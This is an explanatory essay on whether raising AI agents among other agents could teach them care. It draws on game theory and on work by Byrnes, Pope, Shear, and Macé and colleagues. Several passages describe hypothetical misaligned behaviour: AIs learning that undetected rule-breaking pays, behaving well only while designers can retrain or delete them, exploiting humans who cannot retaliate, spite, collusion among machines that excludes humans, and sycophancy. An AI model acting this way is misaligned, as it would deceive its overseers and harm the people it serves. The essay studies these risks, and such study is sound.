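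The finding fits Byrnes's account but is weak evidence about care, since a baby who looks longer at one scene may like watching kindness without any wish to be kind. Experience evidently matters too. *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior* (*Psychological Science*, 2025) starts from theories that people learn to value others' welfare by linking cues such as smiles with their own rewards, and concludes that associating rewards with others' mental states shapes empathy and prosocial behavior. This is close to the shard theory story of the girl and her brother. The learning still requires some reward to pair with the smile, though a nonsocial one, such as a warm meal, might be enough.

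Proof that humans are born with sympathy would show that evolution relied on more than a good environment to produce care. That would be reason enough not to expect a good environment alone to produce care in a machine, though it would not show that a machine needs inborn sympathy.

### When designers choose the reward

The obvious reply to both men is that machines don't have to wait for evolution, because developers decide what an agent gets rewarded for. If the trouble with the untrained network is that nothing happens when its companion calms down, they can add a point each time the companion does. Byrnes agrees that the choice of reward matters enormously. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* he notes that reversing the sign of the reward in AlphaZero, the program that taught itself board games, would make it very good at losing.

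Byrnes objects that nobody knows what reward would produce care. An AI can be penalised for lying only when somebody catches the lie, so in practice the penalty punishes getting caught. *Reward Function Design*, a companion post, extends this argument to every reward that depends only on outward behaviour. An AI that breaks a rule unnoticed and gains by it has been rewarded for doing so, and Byrnes expects a sufficiently capable AI to learn that undetected rule-breaking is good in general.

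He contrasts this with his reaction to an imaginary offer. A supernatural being will give his wife a small bubble tea in exchange for destroying a planet of happy aliens, and nobody will ever know. He would refuse, partly because, on his account, just thinking about the aliens' deaths feels bad. He infers that the human reward system responds to what a person thinks as well as to what they visibly do. An artificial version would need some way of reading the agent's thoughts, which is close to what Cannell hoped to get by locating the circuits that model others' wishes.

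Someone asked Byrnes whether multi-agent worlds like Softmax's could be used to search for good rewards automatically. He answered that even a clever search is no use if every candidate reward leads to a dangerous AI. But he accepted that trial and error would be needed to set the strength of each drive, because people at either extreme of almost any drive do badly.

On this view, multi-agent training could still be useful, but only for tuning a drive that somebody has already designed. Byrnes may be too pessimistic about rewards for outward behaviour. His argument assumes an agent clever enough to distinguish "be honest" from "don't get caught" and trained often enough in situations where the two lead to different behaviour. A reward that is right nearly all the time might instil honesty before the agent finds the exceptions. Nobody has shown that it would, and the CoinRun results give some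 reason to doubt it.

Yudkowsky's third premise also looks different for a language model. Its designers never programmed it to respond to kindness, but it has learned from human text how people do, and it may respond the same way. Byrnes attributes the mostly acceptable behaviour of such models to this imitation. He expects imitation to matter less in future systems that get most of their ability from reward, and in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* he argues that a superintelligence would differ systematically from today's models even if it grew out of research on them. One commenter on his call for reward design thinks pretraining supplies a range of possible behaviours and reinforcement learning selects among them. If so, a cooperative upbringing could bring out kindness already present in the model, much as it does in a child.

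## The view that games teach strategy, not care

Yudkowsky and Byrnes doubt that a social world can do much for a mind without social drives. Other sceptics accept that agents learn a great deal from one another, but think they learn strategy rather than care. An agent rewarded individually learns how other players respond to its behaviour. If they repay help and punish cheating, it learns to help them and not to cheat. That gives it no reason to help a player who can neither repay nor punish, and humans may one day be in that position.

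### When cooperation pays

The argument starts from a standard result about the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs are the same as before (3 each if both players cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the other if only one defects). Suppose the partner plays grim trigger, which means it cooperates until the other player defects once and then defects forever.

Let g be the weight that a player puts on the next round compared with the present one. It combines the discount on later rewards with the chance that there will be another round at all. A player that discounts by 0.99, in a game with a 90% chance of continuing each time, has a g of about 0.89. If it always cooperates, its total is

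3 + 3g + 3g² + … = 3/(1 − g)

If it defects straight away, it gets 5 once. After that the partner always defects, so the best it can do is defect too and collect 1 a round:

5 + g + g² + … = 5 + g/(1 − g)

Multiplying both totals by 1 − g shows that cooperation does at least as well as defection only if 3 ≥ 5 − 4g, which means g must be at least one half. Waiting a few rounds before defecting doesn't help, because the player faces the same choice each round.

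| Weight on the next round (g) | Always cooperate | Defect at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 5.25 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 |

A completely selfish player with a g of 0.9 will therefore cooperate with this partner for as long as the game lasts. A selfish player must value the future more to cooperate steadily with a more forgiving partner. Against the copycat from the first section, a player can defect, be exploited for one round in return, and then go back to cooperating. It gets 5 and then 0 over those two rounds instead of 3 and 3, which is worth doing if 5 is more than 3 + 3g, or whenever g is below two thirds. So a selfish player with a g of 0.6 would cooperate steadily with the partner who never forgives and keep cheating the copycat.

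The calculation shows which behaviour the reward favours, but trained agents don't do this algebra, so a particular agent may not learn that behaviour. Simple learners often fail to cooperate even when cooperation would have brought them more reward, as a later section describes.

Some language models play roughly as the calculation would suggest. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two players repeatedly choose a quantity, and each can raise its own profit by choosing more than is best for the pair. The researchers interrupted a run of cooperation by making the opponent jump to 5.625. The language model responded by raising its choice to 5, and when the opponent dropped to 2.5 in the next round, the model returned to the cooperative level of 3.75. Its altruism also faded as the end of the game approached and vanished when there was no future cooperation left to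 enforce. A strategist would do the same, since g is zero in the last round. The model may also have learned this pattern from human writing, since people in laboratory games often become less cooperative near the end too.

Other results are harder to explain as strategy. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) sorts models by how they react to a partner's last move. The "grudge-holder" type cooperates more than 60% of the time after the partner has cooperated and less than 3% of the time after a defection, which is close to grim trigger. Another type cooperates more after the partner defects than after it cooperates, which makes no strategic sense. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), the models' choices depended more on their own previous move than on their partner's. The researchers caution that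 this doesn't show why the models cooperated. Still, an agent that mostly repeats its own moves might keep helping a partner who couldn't punish it, out of habit.

### A partner who cannot retaliate

A partner that can't tell when it has been cheated, or can't respond, is as easy to exploit as the constant cooperator in the first section. Defecting against it earns 5 points a round and cooperating earns 3, whatever the value of g. The more patient a player is, the more it gains by defecting, since it expects to collect the extra 2 points for longer.

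The threat of losing a partner's cooperation can weaken gradually. It deters the player because the player would drop from 3 points a round to whatever it gets after the partner stops cooperating, which is 1 point in the original game. If it gets P points instead, the same calculation shows that cooperation is in the player's interest only if g is at least 2/(5 − P). When P is 2, g must be at least two thirds, and when P is 2.5, it must be at least 0.8. Once the player can get 3 points a round without the partner's help, the threat of losing that help no longer deters it.

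Humans could end up with little power to repay or punish a very capable AI. Today's systems depend on people for electricity, chips, repairs and money, all of which people could withhold. An AI that could run the power stations and factories with other machines would lose little if humans stopped cooperating, and it might be able to prevent them from doing anything worse. If it had learned from its games to cooperate only with those who could repay or punish it, it would have no reason left to cooperate with humans.

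*ChatGPT Self Portrait*, a post about how chatbots describe the way their users treat them, quotes Yudkowsky making a similar point. He says that humans reciprocate because evolution gave them the habit, and that reciprocity makes strategic sense only towards others who have negotiating power and are good enough at predicting one's choices. The prediction requirement looks too strict for repeated games, since even a selfish player will reciprocate with a simple copycat. The requirement of negotiating power is harder to dismiss. The post recommends treating chatbots well, partly because it gets better results from them, but expresses doubt that this can work in the long run, because people won't have enough leverage to make reciprocity worthwhile for an advanced AI. The AI might still reciprocate if it did so without calculating, or if its treatment of humans was tied to how AIs treated one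 another, which the post calls "a slim hope".

### Keeping the threat alive

*Half-baked alignment idea*, a forum post, proposes protecting weaker agents by training agents of widely different intelligence together, so that nearly all of them can expect to meet a much smarter one eventually. It takes several agents to get food, and there is plenty if they cooperate. Weaker agents can join forces against a stronger one. Sometimes an agent is the smartest for a while, until a smarter one arrives and treats it according to how it treated less intelligent agents. The author hopes that a superintelligent AI trained this way would treat humans as it would want an even smarter mind to treat it.

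Extending the earlier calculation shows how strong this deterrent might be. Suppose each defection has a probability q of bringing lasting punishment, and otherwise goes unnoticed. Cooperation is then in a player's interest if q is at least (1 − g)/g. That threshold is one in nine when g is 0.9 and about one in a hundred when g is 0.99. A patient agent could therefore have a selfish reason to treat weak partners well even if it thought a powerful judge was unlikely to turn up. But an AI that had found nothing stronger than itself, and expected nothing stronger to appear, would put q near zero and so lack this reason.

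Commenters on the post raised objections of this kind. One pointed out that an AI that goes on learning after training will notice if it can do well without humans. Another objection was that the most successful agents might be mostly fair but cheat any partner too stupid to vote against them. If votes decide which agents are trustworthy, a powerful AI could build many small, loyal AIs to vote for it. And if agents win rewards by convincing others that they are cooperative, the training might keep producing better liars and more suspicious judges.

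Designers could penalise agents that cheat the weak, much as a few unusual levels corrected the CoinRun agent. This would protect the helpless partner, but it would also put the agent in a second repeated game, with the designers, who can retrain or delete it. An agent that worked out it was in training would have a good reason to behave well towards everyone only while the designers kept that power. The hope is that the agent might come to care about others before it was clever enough to work out that it was in training, and would then want to keep caring. Ngo relied on similar timing when he suggested teaching obedience early.

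Adding other agents' rewards to an agent's own doesn't fully solve the problem either. An agent seeking a high total could create many agents that are very easy to please and neglect existing ones. In a small game it has no way to do this, so training wouldn't teach it not to.

### What else competition rewards

So far, the worst thing the games have taught agents is indifference to those who don't matter to their success. Competition could also produce the deception and desire for power that worry Ngo, and it might even teach agents to want to harm others.

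Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, examine this possibility for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how AI could lead to extremely bad outcomes. They call an agent spiteful if, at least in some conditions, it is "intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences". This includes a general wish to harm, vengefulness, and hatred of a particular group.

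The simplest way to train agents to be spiteful is to score them against each other. Suppose two agents have 10 points each, and one can give up a point to destroy 3 of the other's. If training strengthens whatever raises an agent's own score, this move will tend to disappear, because it lowers that score. If developers keep only the agent that finishes ahead, the agent that makes the move wins 9 to 7. Leagues and tournaments often select agents this way, and an agent that simply liked to see others do badly would do well in them.

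Spite can also benefit an agent because other agents know about it. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If a driver would visibly enjoy a crash, other drivers will swerve. Similarly, an agent that would accept heavy losses to hurt an opponent may get better terms from anyone who wants to avoid a fight.

One of Macé and colleagues' examples involves grim trigger. Two agents that play it will cooperate for ever, so neither ever carries out the punishment, and training never penalises a punishment that is far too harsh. A plain desire to hurt cheats might also be simpler for a network to learn than how much punishment would deter them. The threat that makes cooperation worthwhile in the calculation above could therefore leave an agent with an unlimited desire for revenge, which nobody would see until another agent wronged it, perhaps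 by accident. A commenter on *Half-baked alignment idea* imagined an AI that sees someone give a friend an affectionate pat on the back, takes it for an attack, and feels justified in stepping in.

Training in rival groups carries a related risk. Macé and colleagues mention the hypothesis that human hostility to outsiders evolved because groups competed for resources only one side could have. They suggest that machines might acquire the same hostility if groups of agents compete for scarce resources, or if training selects groups by their relative performance. Such agents could still be very loyal to their own group.

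Macé and colleagues mostly propose changing the games. Developers could score agents on their absolute results, give them some reward for benefiting others, search for situations that provoke spite and penalise it there, and replace contests that only one side can win with other tasks that teach the same skills. They aren't confident that this will work. They note that people will sometimes want AIs to punish uncooperative behaviour, and that nobody has a good test for whether an agent punishes to deter or because it likes to. Their argument is theoretical, and they report no experiments in which trained agents became spiteful.

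Machines that cooperate with each other could harm people even without spite. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2020) scored research fields by how much they help prevent risks comparable to human extinction. He gave multi-agent reinforcement learning 2 out of 10, compared with 8 for research on how AI systems reach their decisions. He expected companies to use it mainly to run fleets of fast-interacting machines, which might themselves endanger society. He thought the most useful work in the field was getting separately trained agents to cooperate in competitive settings, because that could prevent destructive conflicts in which humans would be bystanders. But he warned that even this work makes it easier for machines to collude "at the exclusion of humans", who might gradually lose influence and eventually be displaced.

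Critch describes his scores as entirely subjective. He gave the field 6 out of 10 for educational value because it lets researchers see directly how hard it is to make groups of agents behave well. He was rating the whole field, not the specific hope that social training might produce care. His warning still applies to that hope, because agents trained together may learn to work very well with each other, and the better they cooperate, the less they need anyone else.

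### The reply from human evolution

The best reply to this view is that evolution rewarded self-interest at least as much as any of these games do. Natural selection favoured whatever left more copies of a person's genes, not kindness as such. Yet people sit with dying friends who no longer recognise them, and some give a kidney to a stranger. Nobody can repay or punish them in these cases, so people who only calculated their own advantage would not cooperate. A process that rewards only an individual's own success can therefore produce individuals who care about others for their own sake.

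Revenge is a less attractive example of the same thing. It probably evolved as a deterrent, but Macé and colleagues cite a 2019 review which found that people in economic games take revenge even on partners they know they won't meet again, so they seem to want it for its own sake.

Selfish selection could have favoured real care in at least two ways. First, calculating is risky. A player with a g of 0.9 loses by cheating if the chance of lasting punishment is more than one in nine, and people are not very good at judging whether they will get away with something. Someone who was fond of their companions and didn't consider cheating them might have done better on average than someone who looked for safe opportunities to cheat and sometimes misjudged them.

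The second is that people can often tell whether someone cares. A person who cares makes a better partner than one who only behaves well when watched, so people who can tell the difference will choose the one who cares. *Half-baked alignment idea* makes this point in reply to the worry about liars, arguing that genuine altruism is hard to fake, so having some of it was an advantage. Macé and colleagues mention a theoretical result that supports the argument but also limits it. In models where evolution acts on preferences, it doesn't select for regard for others if nobody can observe an agent's preferences.

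The reply refutes the claim that individual reward can only produce selfish agents. It is much weaker evidence of how often such training would produce care. Human evolution is a single case, and people cite it because it turned out well. Evolution also produced a desire for revenge and hostility to outsiders, and nobody knows how many other social species under similar pressures would have come to care about strangers.

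Most proposed training also lacks several conditions that may have mattered for humans. Early humans lived largely among relatives, had a long and helpless childhood, and had faces that showed much of what they felt. An artificial agent has none of these unless someone adds them. Its co-players might find it easier to read than a person if researchers learn to interpret its network and show them the results, or much harder if they see only the text it writes for them.

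The argument from bad calculation is also weaker for machines. A network can play millions of rounds and has plenty of capacity to learn which partners can retaliate. If some of its training partners never can, it will tend to learn to exploit them. If all of them can, the CoinRun problem arises again when the network first meets a partner that can't. The network might treat that partner kindly, but researchers would need tests that distinguish care from strategy to find out.

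Even an AI that came to care as people do might not be safe for humans, because people care very little about creatures unlike themselves. Someone who would never hurt a neighbour will build a garage on top of an ants' nest without much thought. Byrnes fears that an AI's compassion might stop at other AIs, in which case it could harm humans with as little thought.

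## The view that human data already supplies the upbringing

Language models are trained on a large amount of human writing, including quarrels, apologies, advice columns and novels, before they interact with other agents. Some researchers think a model already learns from this text what a simulated childhood is meant to teach, so raising it among other agents would add little.

Agents in a game learn only the consequences that its designers build in. Human writing describes many that a simple game may lack, such as a friend finding out that a compliment was false. It is also mostly about people, which matters if agents trained together might learn to be decent only to one another. It may even make up for the social drives that a model lacks, though the model learns about cruelty and fraud from the same writing.

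### Pope's case against copying childhood

Quintin Pope, who put forward shard theory with Alex Turner, said in a 2023 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP that the best way to align an AI is to have it form values, as far as possible, by the same underlying process that forms human ones. This makes him seem likely to want to raise an AI like a child. He argued that nobody can list everything that matters about human values, and compared the problem to copying a painting. A photograph gets the colours almost exactly right but misses whatever the photographer didn't think to record, such as the texture of the brushwork. Someone who paints a copy gets the colours slightly wrong but reproduces some of the texture without having to think of it.

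The host, Daniel Filan, asked why shard theorists weren't then trying to replicate childhood. Pope answered that ordinary training already resembles human learning in the ways that matter. He thinks the brain learns mostly by predicting what it will sense next, with a smaller amount of reward steering what it has learned. Developers train language models in much the same way. He could imagine changes that would make training more like the brain's learning, but he thought they would either make little difference or happen anyway as models grew. Shard theorists also lacked the resources to experiment on the training process at anything like the scale of a brain.

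Pope's evidence for the resemblance includes studies that compared brain recordings with the internal activity of language models processing the same text. A linear formula could predict the brain activity from the model's activity, and its predictions were much more accurate with a trained model than with an untrained one. This suggests that brains and trained models represent language in similar ways, but it provides little evidence about their values.

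He also pointed out that blind people have much the same morals as everyone else, although they grow up with very different sensory data and evolution probably never adapted human learning to blindness. He concluded that it is "weirdly easy to learn morality" from varied data. But a blind child still has the usual reward circuits and still gets hugged, scolded and left out of games. The example shows that morality doesn't depend on sight, but not that it can develop without social drives or a social life, neither of which a language model has in the ordinary sense.

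Pope had also tested several OpenAI models. He described a button that would make the model hate humans, and argued that the model should press it because it would be glad afterward that it had. The earliest model agreed. A later one refused but couldn't explain what was wrong with the argument, and GPT-4 pointed out that the argument confused the model's present preferences with its future ones. Pope doubted that OpenAI had trained the models on such questions. The tests were informal, though, and a model can see the flaw in an argument for hating humans without caring about humans.

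Pope also thinks some features of human moral development would be bad to copy. A person can think about moral philosophy for a while and adopt a completely different outlook without any outward sign. Pope considers it much safer that GPT-4's parameters changed only when its developers ran a training step, using inputs and outputs they could inspect.

Neither Pope nor Turner appears to have abandoned this position. Later in 2023 Pope and Nora Belrose published an essay arguing that AI is easy to control. Byrnes disagreed in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, where he reports that they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Pope doesn't claim that learning like a human guarantees a good result. He told Filan that some humans are evil, so a theory of human values that ruled out evil would be wrong.

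### How long the effects of pretraining last

If pretraining gives a model its upbringing, the effects should persist through later training. Several studies suggest that they do. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of a human. Developers build reward models from existing language models, and these ten had inherited biases about values from the models underlying them. The reward models used to correct a language model's values can therefore carry biases from pretraining themselves. *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, from Harvard's Kempner Institute, found that the choice of base model and pretraining data had persistent effects on values, compared with the choice of feedback data or alignment method.

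In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers gave models extra text about well-behaved AI systems before the final stages of training. The models behaved better, and some of the improvement remained after training on more than four million examples of how an assistant should respond.

These findings, like Brown and Young's with maze agents, show that early training has lasting effects, but the effects can be bad as well as good.

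### Raising a model on rewritten text

In *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025), Aydin, Cyron and colleagues agree that pretraining forms a model's values, but they think ordinary pretraining is a poor upbringing. The model learns to imitate any of the many different authors in its training text. Developers train it to behave well only afterwards, and users can often get round this training with a clever prompt. Aydin and colleagues would rewrite the training text as the experiences of a single character.

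In the simplest version, the text of *Moby Dick* would begin with the narrator saying that he is reading it today. The model would then learn every fact from the same first-person narrator. The rewritten text could also include the narrator's reactions, such as his thoughts on the biography of a scientist who faked data and had to keep lying to hide it. The narrator might learn about forestry from a kind grandfather who also talks about looking after the land, instead of from an encyclopedia entry. The material would run from simple to difficult. Lessons on honesty would start with definitions, move on to historical cases of corruption, and end with dilemmas in medicine, journalism and law.

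Nobody could rewrite that much text by hand, so an existing language model would do it. That model's good behaviour may be easy to break, but nobody would be trying to break it while it wrote. Aydin and colleagues hope that a new model trained on the result would learn values and skills together, making them hard to separate. They accept that such a model might adapt less easily to different products, and that developers would have to commit to a set of values from the start.

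They offer all this as an idea to consider and report no experiment. The closest tests changed the training text much less. *Alignment Pretraining* changed how much the models read about good AI behaviour, but didn't turn the text into one character's life. In a 2023 paper that Pope and Aydin and colleagues all mention, Tomasz Korbak and colleagues labelled pretraining text by how good it was. The model learned to produce both good and bad text, and its users could then ask for the good kind.

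The proposal also conflicts with its own account of social learning. Aydin and colleagues argue that people acquire empathy and trust by taking part in social life, whereas today's models only observe it during pretraining. But their remedy is a set of scripted conversations for the model to predict. The grandfather's next line is already written, so nothing the model produces can change how he responds. The model is still an observer, even if the text calls one of the speakers "I". An agent in a multi-agent game does take part, because its behaviour changes what the others do.

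The sample dialogue is also a poor lesson in care. The grandfather says, "If you're kind to others, they'll be kind to you," and the narrator agrees, but that is a point-seeker's reason for being kind. Someone would have to decide which reasons for kindness the rewritten text should contain, much as a game designer has to decide what to reward.

### Shear's mirror

Emmett Shear, who runs Softmax, also thinks that today's models lack a self, but he doesn't think text can supply one. In a late-2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures?*, he called a chatbot "a mirror with a bias". He said it has no coherent desires or goals, so it mostly reflects the user's. He compared this to Narcissus falling in love with his reflection. He would rather put chatbots in group conversations, because a chatbot talking to five people can't mirror all of them at once.

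To find what he thinks is missing, Shear would look for states that a system keeps returning to, as a body returns to its normal temperature, and then for layers that keep track of those states. One layer might register that the body is too hot, which he thinks is where pain and pleasure begin. Higher layers would amount to feelings and thought. He counts six layers in all and is certain that language models don't have them, because their attention spans are too short, but he gave no measurements to support this.

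He defines care as how much weight a being gives to different states of the world. Caring about his son, for example, means giving weight to his son's condition. He guesses that states acquire this weight by correlating with survival and reproduction in evolution, or with reward in a trained system. By this account, a language model already cares about whatever correlated with success in its training. A chatbot that learned from users' ratings would care about pleasing the user, which would explain the mirroring. Softmax's agents have the same problem, because they would come to care about whatever correlated with points.

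The 2026 post *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* gives Shear some support. It notes that training on human preferences led to sycophancy in ChatGPT, even though the datasets were meant to teach good traits. But it also describes the assistant that emerges from the later stages of training as having coherent traits, which a mirror wouldn't have, and which influence what it does when it acts on its own. Shear himself said that the leading chatbots' personalities were becoming more distinct, though he regards them as simulated. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind said in the same interview that language models had made some supposedly difficult problems easier. People used to worry that a robot told to clean a room would throw out the baby, but learning from human text seems to have taught models a good deal about what people mean.

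Like Shear, Pope has noticed how changeable models are, but this doesn't trouble him. He told Filan that a GPT model can act on almost any values, depending on its prompt, and that people also switch goals as their situation changes. The two men disagree more sharply about moral learning. Shear thinks being moral means continuing to learn, as people did when they realised that slavery was wrong, and he thinks a child who only follows rules is dangerous. Many people who turned against slavery must have done so privately at first, and Pope wants to prevent that kind of unseen change in an AI.

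### Three predictions about multi-agent training

Neither man has made a forecast in these terms, but their arguments imply different predictions about whether training a pretrained language model among other agents would lead it to treat others better, worse or no differently than before.

Shear's argument implies that a model trained among other agents will treat them better. He says current models behave badly in groups because they can't tell when to speak, which he attributes to training on well-defined tasks such as coding, mathematics and helping one user at a time. Models learned to write good emails by training on all kinds of language, and he thinks social skill needs the same breadth. Softmax's agents would practise forming teams, breaking them up and coping with changed rules, and would specialise only afterwards. This experience should help a model understand its partners better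 and depend less on copying them.

Pope's view implies that the training will make little difference, at least if the games don't reward bad behaviour. He regards reward training as roughly a way of sampling from what the model already does, keeping the cases that score well:

P(behaviour | high score) ∝ P(behaviour) × P(high score | behaviour)

Suppose a pretrained model meets a partner that can't retaliate. The model treats the partner kindly 90% of the time and exploits it 10% of the time. The effect of training depends on which behaviour scores well. Each round in the table reweights the model's behaviour once according to those scores.

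| Chance of a high score if kind | Chance if exploitative | Kind after one round | Kind after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 97% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 20% | 80% | 69% | 12% |

The formula can therefore produce any of the three outcomes. In the last row, the model starts out mostly kind but quickly loses the habit because the game rewards exploitation. A developer should expect this result from training a pretrained model on the original prisoner's dilemma with partners that can't retaliate, since exploiting them always earns a higher reward. A rule that only reweights existing behaviour can't produce behaviour the model never shows. Shear would presumably say this is why group skills need new training.

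Pope has his own reasons to worry about damage. He described a language model that OpenAI or another developer had rewarded so strongly for positive text that it turned every conversation towards a wedding party.

Pope also mentioned pretrained models that represent well whether one sentence follows from another. After further training on that task, such a model may instead rely on whether the sentences share many words, which works on the training examples but fails elsewhere. By analogy, multi-agent training might leave a model's understanding of kindness intact but tie its behaviour to something narrower, such as whether the partner can retaliate. At the time of the interview, he was researching how to detect unexpected changes in a model's behaviour after further training, including changes nobody had thought to look for.

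Higher scores in the games would fit all three predictions, since a model can become a better player while treating others better, worse or the same. A fairer test would measure how the model treats partners that have nothing to offer it, both before and after training. It would also need a second copy of the model, given the same amount of extra training without other agents, because any further training might change how a model behaves.

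## Should reward go to the team or to the individual?

A game can make a model kinder or more exploitative, depending on which behaviour it rewards. Individual rewards give agents an incentive to exploit each other. A team reward removes that incentive, but it also means that agents never have to choose between their own interests and someone else's.

### Pooling the points

Suppose two players make the same moves as in the original prisoner's dilemma, but each now receives the sum of both players' points.

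| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 + 3 = 6 | 0 + 5 = 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5 + 0 = 5 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

If the other player cooperates, cooperating earns 6 and defecting earns 5. If the other player defects, cooperating earns 5 and defecting earns 2. Cooperating is better either way, so cooperation doesn't depend on the threat of retaliation or on how much the players value later rounds. The game no longer meets Leibo and colleagues' definition of a social dilemma. Exploiting a cooperator now earns less than mutual cooperation, so greed is no longer a reason to defect, and mutual defection earns less than being exploited, so fear is no longer a reason either.

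The players still have to coordinate, which can be very hard in a larger game. They have to discover which combinations of actions raise the total and then each do their part. For many purposes, coordination is all an engineer wants. Someone who owns every robot in a warehouse, for example, has no reason to give them separate interests.

A team reward also strengthens helping in cases where an individual reward would weaken it. In the original game, a player facing a constant defector gets 0 points for cooperating and 1 for defecting. In the pooled game, it gets 5 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. Training therefore favours the move a player would choose if it valued its partner's points as much as its own.

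As with Softmax's benchmark, though, a shared score doesn't show whether an agent cares about its partner or only wants points. The total also doesn't reflect how the points are divided. An agent that wanted only a high total would rather one player got 5 points and the other none than both got 1. A partner with interests of its own could exploit such an agent indefinitely.

*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) includes a game, Checkers, in which a team reward favours behaviour that looks like self-sacrifice. A wall of lemons stands between two players and some apples. The team gains 10 points when the first player eats an apple and loses 10 when it eats a lemon. The second player's apples and lemons are worth only 1 and −1. The team does best if the second player eats the lemons that are in the way and leaves the apples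 to its teammate. With an individual reward, the second player would lose a point for every lemon and gain nothing from its teammate's apples, but with a team reward it gives up nothing because it has no score of its own.

### Credit and lazy agents

A team reward is harder to learn from because every agent receives the same number. Suppose one agent carries home something valuable while its teammate walks in circles. Both receive the same points, so training makes the walking more likely as well as the carrying. Later the teammate may do something useful just as the first agent blunders, and training will then discourage the useful action. Credit assignment, the task of working out whose actions produced the reward, gets harder as teams grow. In a team of ten equally productive agents, about nine tenths of each agent's reward comes from what the others did.

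Rewarding the whole team can produce a lazy agent. Sunehag and colleagues give the example of two footballers who learn from the number of goals their team scores. One becomes a better shot than the other. The team usually does worse when the weaker player shoots, so that player learns to stop shooting and never improves. More generally, an agent has to try things out to get better, and it may get in its teammate's way while doing so. A lazy agent still receives the full team reward when its teammate does the work, so a shared reward can fail to teach agents to help.

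Sunehag and colleagues' remedy is value decomposition. Many reinforcement learners estimate a Q-value for each available action, which is the total future reward they expect if they take it. In value decomposition, each agent has its own network, which estimates a value from what that agent alone has seen and done. The program adds these estimates together and treats the sum as a prediction of the team's future reward:

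Q(team) ≈ Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ

When the prediction is wrong, training adjusts all the networks to reduce the error. The agents never receive separate rewards, but their estimates can still differ. Suppose the team earns 5 points whenever agent 1 delivers a parcel, and agent 2 is too far away to see it. Only agent 1's network has the information to predict those points, so with training its estimate rises before a delivery, and agent 2's doesn't. *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (2023) describes the method as giving each agent credit according to how well its own situation and action predict the team's return.

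Sunehag and colleagues saw this happen in the game Fetch. Two agents collected objects from the far side of a map, earning the team 3 points for each pick-up and 5 for each delivery. After training, an agent's estimate jumped shortly before its own delivery, although the agents were never told which of them had earned the points. The agents can also work separately once training ends, because if each picks the action with its own highest estimate, together they pick the combination with the highest sum.

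The sum of the players' separate estimates is only an approximation. In the pooled prisoner's dilemma, switching from defecting to cooperating adds 3 points if the other player defects but only 1 if it cooperates. Estimates that ignore the other player's move can't reflect this difference.

Even so, designs with value decomposition did much better than two alternatives when Sunehag and colleagues compared them on seven two-player tasks, training each design ten times on each task. In one alternative, the agents learned independently from the team reward, and in the other, a single network controlled both agents. With value decomposition, though, one agent could still end up idle in a version of Fetch where the agents had to share one narrow corridor. The researchers solved this by having both agents use the same network, so that whatever one learned the other learned too, and by telling each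 agent which role it had.

Value decomposition gives each agent something like a personal score without bringing back the dilemma. Taking points from a teammate doesn't raise the team's total, so agents have no reason to learn to do it.

### Agents that keep their own points

Du and colleagues note that individual rewards are easier to learn from. However, selfish learners often settle into behaviour that leaves everyone worse off. In Leibo and colleagues' Gathering game, the learners attacked each other when apples were scarce. In Wolfpack, a second game by the same researchers, individual rewards could lead to teamwork.

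In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal around a small map. When one touches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward. The researchers varied that distance and the bonus each wolf got if both were near. Increasing either led to more captures with both wolves present. Sometimes the wolves met before going after the prey, and sometimes one found the prey and waited beside it for the other. Waiting gets a wolf more reward, though it looks considerate. If the bonus disappeared and the wolves went on learning, they would have no reason to keep waiting.

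Leibo and colleagues also varied the size of the agents' networks while keeping the games the same. Agents with larger networks attacked more in Gathering and hunted together more in Wolfpack. They explain this by saying that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and meeting up to hunt is harder to learn than hunting alone. The larger networks were better at learning the harder behaviour, whether or not it was cooperative. So there is little reason to expect learners to become more cooperative just by becoming more capable.

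Patience didn't reliably help either. In both of Leibo and colleagues' games, agents that gave more weight to later rewards defected more readily. In Gathering, this is probably because attacking a rival brings no apples immediately but lets the attacker pick alone for a while afterwards, which a more patient agent values more. By contrast, patience gives a player more reason to cooperate when its partner punishes defection for ever, as the grim trigger calculation showed.

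### Scores in between

Many scoring rules lie between a fully shared reward and a fully separate one. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015), in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried several with the two-player video game Pong. A player who missed the ball always lost 1 point. The other player's reward ranged from +1, as in the usual game, to −1, which made every miss equally bad for both. The researchers trained a pair of agents under each rule, then had the pair play ten games.

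| Points for getting the ball past the other player | Average hits per rally | Average frames before the next serve |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 7 | 114 |
| +0.5 | 7 | 148 |
| 0 | 4 | 408 |
| −0.5 | 6 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 410 | 592 |
| −1 | 655 | 393 |

Cooperation jumped rather than growing steadily as the players' interests came together. When a player lost half a point for the other's miss, rallies were still slightly shorter than in ordinary competitive Pong. At three quarters of a point they became very long. Rally lengths in the last two rows varied enormously around their averages, because some pairs of shots led to a stable pattern, with both paddles at the top edge and the ball going straight back and forth, while other rallies soon ended. Tampuu and colleagues suspect that a more accurate learning method would have produced clear cooperation at a smaller penalty, so the position of the jump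 may not mean much.

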